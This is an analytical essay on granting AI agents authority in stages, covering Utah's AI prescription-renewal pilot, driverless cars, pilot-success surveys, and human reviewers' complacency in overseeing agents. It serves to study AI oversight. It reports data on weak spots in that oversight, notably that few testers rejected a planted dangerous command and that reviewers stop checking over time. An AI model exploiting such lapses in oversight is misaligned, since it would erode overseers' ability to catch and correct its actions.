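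The patient first proves their identity and photographs the old label or pill bottle. The system compares this with a national database of prescription records, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in health. It either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the patient to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new medicine or change a dose.

The list of eligible drugs has about 190 entries. It excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory tests, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The last exclusion is not absolute, because the office also proposes that patients taking apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which prevent blood clots, should have current laboratory results on file before the system renews their prescriptions.

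One physician told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that blood thinners can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer, and that patients' circumstances often change within six months. The state has since removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the system sends renewals directly and physicians review every one afterwards. In the third phase, physicians review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

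Published accounts disagree about what the 250 refers to. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported at the launch that physicians would review 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, but the signed contract counts 250 patients in total. The state later changed the rule, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group and with the office's approval.

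The new rule is much stricter. Under the old one, the system could have qualified to renew blood thinners on its own after 250 patients who mostly took cholesterol tablets. The contract's drug list has at least nine classes, so if the groups follow those classes, physicians will review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list advances. By the rule of three, a group with 250 flawless renewals could still have a failure rate of up to 1.2 per cent.

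### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. They wanted more information on the other 9 per cent. The system referred the remaining 28 per cent of cases to physicians, who considered 69 per cent of these referrals appropriate and 31 per cent too cautious.

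Physicians agreed with the system on about 85 of every 100 requests. They thought it was too cautious on about nine and too ready to renew on six or seven. The last group matters most for safety, but a single agreement rate would combine it with the harmless disagreements about excess caution.

Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that the state had cited a higher figure, agreement of more than 99 per cent. In the contract, a figure of that size comes from an earlier study of 500 urgent-care consultations, which two of Doctronic's founders co-wrote. The system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 per cent of those cases, but its leading diagnosis matched in only 81 per cent. The study didn't test prescription renewals, so 91 per cent is the right figure for the pilot.

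The other figure, 97 per cent, does come from the pilot. When the first physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case, and the state counted the renewal as appropriate if either of them approved it. For the total to rise from 91 to 97 per cent, the second physician must have approved about two-thirds of these cases. No second physician checked the renewals that the first had approved, so this method could only raise the score. A fairer test would give two physicians the same random sample of cases without telling either what the other had decided.

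The physicians also judged each case on the information that the system had gathered. If the system failed to ask about a recent hospital stay, the physician reviewing the case might have missed it too and approved the renewal. In a better audit, a physician would interview some of the patients independently.

The reviewing physicians work for Doctronic, which gains from a good result, but the state has begun an independent review. Utah officials reported in *Healthcare AI*, their slides for the medical licensing board, that physicians agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other, and that the disagreements generally involved mild risks. If the independent review confirms this, 91 per cent agreement with one physician may be about the most any renewal system could achieve.

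After three months, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to manipulate the system. The office said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because most measurements of benefits belong to later phases.

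### The licensing board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that a renewal is a clinical decision that requires someone to check that the dose is still right and the medicine still works. Without that check, patients could spend months or years on outdated treatment.

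The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that physicians were still approving every renewal, that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time. They also noted that the board's role is advisory.

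The reply answers the demand for immediate suspension well, since a patient in phase one gets a physician's decision as well as the system's. It is weaker on the board's larger worry about what happens after phase one. The contract names agreement with physicians as a benchmark for leaving that phase but gives no figure that the system must reach, so officials have to decide what is good enough after they have seen the results.

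Relations have improved since then, and a board working group now meets the AI office regularly. The pilot was still in phase one in August. In October, the Hungarian news site Origo reported that a physician still had to approve every renewal (*Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?*, 2026). The contract's first 12 months ended that month, and the state doesn't appear to have announced whether it will extend the pilot.

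The state has set stricter requirements for newer pilots. One such pilot lets an app from Nolla Health prescribe acne creams and gels without a doctor writing the prescription. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Nolla was the first company to meet the licensing board before approval.

| Part of the gate | Doctronic's renewals | Nolla's acne prescriptions |
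|---|---|---|
| Measure | Agreement with physicians, approval rate and technical success | Agreement with physicians, and failures to stop when the rules require it |
| Threshold | No figure in the contract | At least 95% agreement and no missed stops |
| Cases before the first step | 250 prescriptions in each medication group | 100 patients |
| Judge | Doctronic's physicians, then the state, with an independent review under way | Physicians, with oversight by one whom the licensing board chose |
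| Way back | The state can change or end the pilot | A severe event restores full review immediately |

Nolla's gate is better in most respects, though 100 patients is a small sample for its purpose. An app with a true agreement rate of 90 per cent would have about a 6 per cent chance of scoring 95 or more. The stakes are also lower, because the most likely harm from an acne cream is irritated skin.

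Doctronic would miss Nolla's threshold on the 91 per cent measure but meet it on the 97 per cent one. An organisation therefore has to define the measure as carefully as it sets the threshold, and do so before anyone knows which definition favours the agent.

Phase three has a different problem, which is that reviewing only a sample of renewals can miss all the harmful ones. If the system handled 10,000 renewals a month and one in 1,000 was harmful, a 5 per cent sample would have a 60 per cent chance of including none of the ten harmful renewals, and a 10 per cent sample would have a 35 per cent chance. Physicians could improve these odds by reviewing every renewal of the riskiest drugs and sampling the rest.

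Doctronic may also change the system before then. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune it to approve more requests, since physicians thought some of its referrals too cautious. A looser system would probably also approve some requests that the current one correctly refers, and the cases already reviewed wouldn't show how many. The state seems wary of this. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the AI office as welcoming overcaution in a new system. It also reports that Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes large changes to an accepted tool with less scrutiny than it first received.

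### Waymo and Cruise

Driverless cars have passed through more of these stages than any AI agent in medicine. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and spent years driving with a trained person behind the wheel. In 2017 it invited selected members of the public in the Phoenix area to ride, and began testing there with nobody in the driver's seat. It opened driverless rides to the general public in Phoenix in 2020. It repeated the sequence in San Francisco, carrying its own employees without a driver in 2022 and opening to everyone in 2024. It didn't take paying passengers onto motorways without a driver until late 2025.

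Waymo treated a new city or type of road as a new task, much as Utah now treats a new group of medicines. By September 2025 its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver, and the company reported about 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. In an earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, Waymo's researchers found 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

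This is strong evidence about injuries but weak evidence about deaths, since human drivers at the national average would have had only one or two fatal crashes in 127 million miles. A good overall record can also hide a specific fault. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses about 20 times, and Waymo recalled its software to correct this.

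Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, went through the same California permit system. In August 2023 the state's utilities commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, although city officials objected that the cars were obstructing fire crews. About a week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its active fleet.

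On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but hit her. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after most minor crashes, so ordinary driving would have given Cruise little reason to question the rule.

The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It cited the danger to the public and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Officials said Cruise hadn't shown them the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman, which Cruise disputed. Lawyers hired by Cruise later concluded that employees had tried to play the whole video but had poor internet connections, and that they hadn't mentioned the dragging aloud. In 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed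 a false report about the crash. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business that December.

California was able to withdraw its permission quickly, and one agency stopped the cars within about three weeks. Regulators had less success getting information, because they relied on the company for evidence. An agent's operator should therefore automatically send the full log of any serious incident to whoever decides how much authority the agent has, before the operator's own staff decide which parts matter.

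### How many lives waiting can cost

Cruise's experience suggests that caution is wise, but human drivers kill about 40,000 people a year in the United States. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND modelled road deaths under a policy that allows driverless cars once they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver, and under policies that wait until the cars are 75 or 90 per cent safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all the simulated futures, and the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years.

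If cars that are 10 per cent safer did a tenth of all driving, they would prevent 400 of the 40,000 deaths each year. Waiting ten years for a car that is 90 per cent safer would therefore allow 4,000 deaths that the earlier cars would have prevented. Early release may also bring that safer car sooner, because engineers can use experience from the road to improve the design.

The argument depends on knowing that the cars are 10 per cent safer. Kalra's earlier work with Susan Paddock suggests that no developer could know before release whether its cars would cause 10 per cent fewer deaths. A regulator who aims to approve cars that are 10 per cent safer could approve one that is 10 per cent more dangerous. Early release might still be worthwhile if engineers quickly find and fix the faults, but some people would die in what was effectively an experiment.

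A bad crash can also delay the technology. One crash and its handling ended Cruise's service, along with its chance to save lives. Kalra and Groves's result is therefore a good argument against demanding near-perfection, but a weaker one for skipping the stages that show whether a system is better than the people it replaces.

Utah's AI office makes a similar case for its pilot. In its memorandum, the office cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. It also notes that 22 per cent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and that new patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30 per cent of non-adherence to difficulty getting the prescription, including its cost.

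These figures support having a pilot, but they are little help in deciding how soon it should leave phase one. Patients in phase one already get renewals through the system, after a physician's review. If that review takes an hour, few people with long-term conditions will come to harm while they wait. The main cost of staying in phase one is the physicians' pay.

The cost of physician review gives the company a reason to move past the first stage. Doctronic charged $4 for a renewal at launch. If a physician costs $150 an hour and spends two minutes on each review, the review costs $5, so the company loses money on every renewal. Such a pilot can't stay in its first stage for long unless someone subsidises it, and the state should consider this incentive when the company reports that the system is ready.

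How much people lose by waiting depends on what they use in the meantime. Delaying driverless cars leaves people with human drivers, who are fairly dangerous. Delaying the refund agent leaves customers with employees, who are slower and cost more. A campaign that waits may fall behind a rival, but voters lose very little by not getting its texts.

If approving a refund takes $2 of an employee's time and the agent gets 1 per cent of refunds wrong, approval is worth the money only when the average mistake costs more than $200, even if the employee catches every mistake. The shop can therefore widen the agent's authority in stages. It should stop requiring approval for $20 refunds fairly soon and might keep requiring it for $20,000 refunds indefinitely.

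### Pilots that never reach regular use

Supporters of faster adoption often cite surveys in which most company pilots fail. The best known is *The GenAI Divide* (2025) from NANDA, a project at the MIT Media Lab. News reports summarised it as finding that 95 per cent of AI pilots fail. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior managers at four conferences and reviewed more than 300 public AI projects.

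Their data don't support that summary. About 60 per cent of organisations had looked into AI tools built for specific tasks, 20 per cent had piloted one, and 5 per cent had put one into regular use with a lasting effect on productivity or profit. The 95 per cent therefore includes organisations that never started a pilot, and about a quarter of those that ran one succeeded by this definition. General chatbots did much better. 50 per cent of organisations had tried them, and about 40 per cent had put them into use.

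People who attend AI conferences aren't typical managers, and the definition of success is strict, since a tool that staff use every day would count as a failure if it had no visible effect on profit. NANDA also develops infrastructure for AI agents, and its report recommends tools that learn from use, so its researchers have some interest in concluding that existing tools fall short.

Other surveys measured different things. The research firm IDC, working with the computer maker Lenovo, reported in 2025 that only four of every 33 proofs of concept, or 12 per cent, reached production. S&P Global Market Intelligence surveyed more than 1,000 people in North America and Europe that year and found that the average organisation had scrapped 46 per cent of its proofs of concept. A proof of concept can be a two-week demonstration that nobody expected to launch, and a company that tries 33 ideas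 to find four good ones may be doing well.

None of these surveys can show whether companies were too cautious. A pilot may stop because the agent made dangerous mistakes, in which case the gate worked as intended. It may also stop because the agent saved no money or because the pilot's sponsor changed jobs. Or the pilot may have gone well and then stalled for a year because nobody was responsible for deciding what came next. Only this last case is a cost of waiting. To measure it, researchers would have to follow a group of pilots from the start and record what each gate required, whether the agent met it and how long the decision took.

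The surveys also date from 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since then. But better models don't help a pilot that has no end date and nobody to decide whether to widen the agent's authority. A gate can prevent this delay if it sets a deadline for the judge's decision as well as a standard for the agent.

### Who can overrule a gate

OpenAI now requires one safety review before its staff use a model and another before public release. Its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence that the reviews can stop a release even when that means giving up revenue.

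The first review may matter as much as the second, because staff use isn't automatically low-stakes. Employees are a small and well-informed group of users, but their agents work close to the company's own code and research systems, where a capable model could do serious harm before any customer has used it.

OpenAI carries out these reviews on its own products. Under its Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, an internal safety group assesses the risks and makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate decides, overseen by a board committee. The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

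That exception is reasonable, because holding back a model prevents less harm if an equally dangerous one is already on sale. But competitors release new models constantly, so the company will feel the most pressure to use the exception when its own gate is hurting it the most. If every developer has a similar clause, one careless release could lead them all to loosen their gates.

Utah separates the roles better, because Doctronic needs the AI office's approval to move its system to phase two. However, the office's legal duties include fostering innovation as well as protecting the public, and a successful pilot would reflect well on it. The contract also lets the office's director amend the safety plan in writing after consulting the licensing division. The state has since made the 250-case rule stricter, but it could use the same power to loosen it. The licensing board, which has the least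 to gain from expansion, can only advise.

Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, companies are expected to publish the date of each move to a new phase, the results that justified it, and how often the AI disagrees with human reviewers compared with how often reviewers disagree with each other. This would make it harder for a company to move ahead quietly after missing its benchmark, because outsiders could see that it had and ask why.

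An organisation needs to keep the power to overrule a gate, because gates are sometimes badly designed. The refund shop might discover that its auditors had been counting correct refunds as wrong. But the organisation can make it easier to restrict an agent's authority than to widen it. Any employee who sees a payment go to the wrong person could suspend the agent at once, while raising its limit early would require written reasons and two signatures, one from somebody whose bonus doesn't depend on how many refunds the agent handles.

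## Whether a successful pilot creates too much trust

A gate controls when an organisation officially gives an agent more authority, but people can also give it more unofficially by checking its work less. An employee at the refund shop who has approved 500 correct refunds in a row may barely look at the next one. The shop's rules still require an employee to approve every refund, but in practice the agent is close to paying customers on its own.

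### Trust and trustworthiness

An agent's trustworthiness is how reliably it does a particular job, while trust is an attitude held by the people who depend on it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. It distinguishes trust from reliance, which is behaviour. For example, an employee may distrust the refund agent and still approve everything it proposes because the queue is long.

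Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. A pilot can lead to either error. For example, one embarrassing failure may make staff unwilling to use an agent that makes fewer mistakes than they do.

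Lee and See also use the term "resolution" for how precisely trust follows differences in capability. After 250 refunds without an error, a manager may trust an agent that fails once in 300 cases as much as one that fails once in 30,000. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function. The pilot gives the shop grounds to trust the agent with small refunds to ordinary customers, but a manager who tells colleagues that "the agent works" has dropped that restriction.

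Employees, regulators and customers also base their trust on different evidence. Employees see the agent's work every day. A regulator sees mainly the records that the company supplies, and customers usually see only their own cases. Customers may trust the agent because a regulator allowed it, and the regulator may have allowed it because employees approved nearly all its decisions. If those employees have stopped checking the agent's work, the regulator and customers are relying on a safeguard that no longer works.

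### Why people stop checking

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on complacency, which is poor monitoring of an automated system by the people supervising it. It occurs when their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Both experts and novices become complacent, and practice alone doesn't prevent it.

Complacency can come from sensible use of limited attention rather than laziness. People look where it seems most useful, and they have little reason to check a system that hasn't failed for weeks. Suppose an employee takes two minutes to check a refund. If the agent gets 1 per cent wrong, the employee will come across a mistake about every three hours and 20 minutes of checking. If it gets one in 10,000 wrong, the employee will come across one about every 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks. A better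 agent therefore makes checking less rewarding and gives employees less practice at recognising mistakes.

Complacency can make a pilot's results look better. Say the agent gets 2 per cent of refunds wrong, and employees catch nine in ten of these mistakes at first but only three in ten after a few months. The share of refunds they approve rises from 98.2 to 99.4 per cent, so the agent seems to have improved. But the share of all refunds that are wrong and still reach customers has risen sevenfold, from 0.2 to 1.4 per cent.

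In a recent experiment, people who missed a defect in a coding agent's work were often still confident in the code. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic check in two, and passed the check despite containing a defect in two. The instructions warned that passing didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement. Participants still failed to fix the hidden defect in 43 of 71 cases, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants who were better at Python fixed more defects, but those with more experience of AI agents did not.

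A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, though only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. The second figure comes from only six people, however, and a session of six tasks can't show what happens over months of supervision.

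### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a longer period of ordinary use. Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with its models, including sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, users had to approve each of Claude Code's actions, but they could switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and those with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, during about 9 per cent of its turns, compared with about 5 per cent for new users.

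Anthropic thinks that experienced users have switched to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong, so they may be watching actively even though they approve fewer actions. The Decoder, a technology news site, interpreted the same figures less favorably, saying that experienced users grant agents more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

Fatigue could also explain the rise in automatic approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes users who click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Users who are tired of the prompts have as much reason to turn them off as users who have learned when to trust the agent.

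The interruption rate can't show whether a successful pilot creates too much trust, because many interruptions have nothing to do with catching mistakes. Users stopped Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32 per cent of cases, and because it was slow, hanging or doing too much in 17 per cent. A user who approves each action can reject a bad one without interrupting, so some of the extra interruptions may replace rejections. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks. The figures cover only people who joined after mid-September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by early 2026 was a very heavy user. People who lost trust in the agent may have left long before reaching that many sessions.

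To judge how well users supervise an agent, researchers need to know how many mistakes the users had the chance to catch. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a later experiment in which this number was known. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 per cent, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Some of that fall may reflect differences between testers, since people who click quickly get through more requests.

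An automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. It missed only six that a tester caught, so adding human approval would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automatic check the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own projects. Even so, the result suggests that routine approval is not strong protection, and in normal use people approve 97 per cent of such requests.

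Users are more critical when there is more to think about. They reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of requests for single actions. Asking people fewer questions may therefore be safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more actions to a tiring reviewer can make the outcome worse. Suppose 1,000 actions include ten serious mistakes, eight of them among the 100 riskiest actions. If an employee reviews only those 100 and catches three-quarters of the mistakes in them, six are stopped before they take effect. If the employee reviews all 1,000 and the catch rate falls to 30 per cent, only three are stopped.

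### Why results can shrink at scale

A pilot can create too much trust even if its supervisors stay alert, because the place that runs it may be unusually suitable. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, studied a programme that the company Opower ran with American electricity suppliers. Opower sent households letters that compared their electricity use with their neighbours' and suggested ways to save. The letters reduced electricity use by about 1.7 per cent in the first ten randomised trials, which covered about 508,000 households, and by 1.26 per cent in the next 101 trials.

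Allcott tried to predict the later results from the early ones, adjusting for differences between the households. The predictions were still too high by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points, or a third to a half of the actual effect. Suppliers in richer and more environmentalist areas adopted the programme sooner, and their customers responded more strongly. Many suppliers also began with the households that used the most electricity. When a supplier extended the programme to another group of customers, the effect was on average 0.09 percentage points smaller than in the previous group.

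This didn't require anyone to be misled. Allcott points out that it is cost-effective to begin with the people most likely to respond. Expecting the same result from everyone else is a mistake, and in medicine it can be dangerous. Allcott cites two large trials in the 1990s of an operation for hardening of the carotid artery in the neck. The trials accepted only experienced hospitals and surgeons with low death rates. After they found the operation relatively effective, its use nearly doubled, but death rates were significantly higher at hospitals that hadn't taken part.

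Published results can also be unrepresentative. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) examined 126 trials of nudges, which are small changes to how people encounter a choice, such as a reworded reminder. The trials covered 23 million people and included every trial run by two of the largest government nudge units in the United States. Nudges increased the share of people who took the desired action by an average of 8.7 percentage points in academic journals, compared with 1.4 points in the government trials. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70 per cent of the gap, and that differences between the nudges explain most of the rest.

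So most of this gap arose because the journals had published an unusually successful selection of trials, not because good nudges lost their effect as governments expanded them. The same could happen with agents. If 20 companies each piloted the same agent on 250 cases, and it got 2 per cent of cases wrong on average, two or three of the companies would probably see no more than two mistakes by luck. If only those companies published, the error rate in their reports would be about 0.65 per cent, a third of the real one.

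Selective publication is a likely problem for agent pilots, because vendors decide which customers' results to advertise and companies seldom announce that they have abandoned a trial. Hand-picking pilot sites is almost unavoidable, since the usual advice is to begin with easy tasks and cooperative users. There is less evidence that keen staff inflate results. Volunteers probably write clearer requests and put more effort into making an agent work. But DellaVigna and Linos found, in a 2020 version of their paper, that academics' involvement in the trials did not account for the gap, which counts a little against the idea that enthusiastic experts inflate results.

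Close attention probably matters more for agents than it did for Opower's letters. Opower could post the same letter to a million homes as to a thousand, but the result of an agent pilot depends on the reviewers as well as the agent. At two minutes each, checking the shop's 50 pilot cases a day takes less than two hours. Checking 5,000 a day would take 21 full-time employees. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how reviewers in this position can start approving work reflexively and eventually lose the skills they need, long before any visible failure. A company can, however, copy the agent exactly as long as it keeps the same model, which is an advantage over programmes that depend on new staff in every town.

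### Designing a pilot against misplaced trust

An organisation can plan for these problems before a pilot begins, and choosing sites at random is the remedy with the most direct evidence. Allcott simulated drawing trials at random from Opower's 111 and found that even a fairly small random sample predicted the overall effect better than the earliest trials did. The refund shop could have its software pick requests for the agent at random, so that employees can't choose the easy ones. A company with 30 branches could draw the pilot branches by lot, although one of them might have no time to supervise the agent. The results also apply only to the types of request in the draw, so they don't cover refunds over $20 if the shop excludes those for safety.

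*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests testing reviewers by planting known mistakes in an agent's output, and treating the ones they miss as a sign that they need a break, a different task or retraining. Anthropic's use of dangerous commands shows that planted errors can expose poor checking, but it is less clear that they improve it. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three tasks, the share of hidden defects participants fixed rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second. Every participant received this feedback, so the study cannot separate any effect it had from the effect of practice.

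By the rule of three, an employee who catches 30 planted errors in a row probably misses fewer than one in ten errors of that kind. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and the payment system must cancel any that the employee approves. The planting also needs to continue for as long as the agent is in use, since the extra care that follows a visible failure may last only one task.

Older research on automation supports another remedy, handing the work back to people from time to time. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats this as a well-understood way to prevent complacency. Employees at the shop could decide one day's claims each week without the agent. That would use up some of the time the agent saves, but it would keep them able to take over if the agent lost its authority.

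Publishing every result corrects what outsiders believe. The gap between 8.7 points in academic journals and 1.4 points in the full government record is good evidence of how much a complete record can change the estimated effect. DellaVigna and Linos also asked people to predict the government results. Most forecasters guessed too high, but people who ran nudges professionally were almost exactly right, perhaps because they had seen the ordinary results as well as the impressive ones. Companies would have to announce agent pilots before starting them, or failures could still go unreported. Publication also does little to keep employees alert when they are busy.

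The evidence for a new review after each expansion is less direct. Opower's effects fell as suppliers added customers, so results from the first group poorly predicted those from the next. This supports measuring again, but it doesn't show that organisations act on what they find. The review should report the agent's error rate before corrections and, separately, the share of errors that reviewers catch. If the shop finds that its employees now catch three in ten mistakes, down from nine in ten, it should stop counting their approval as a safeguard for every refund and have them check fewer refunds thoroughly.
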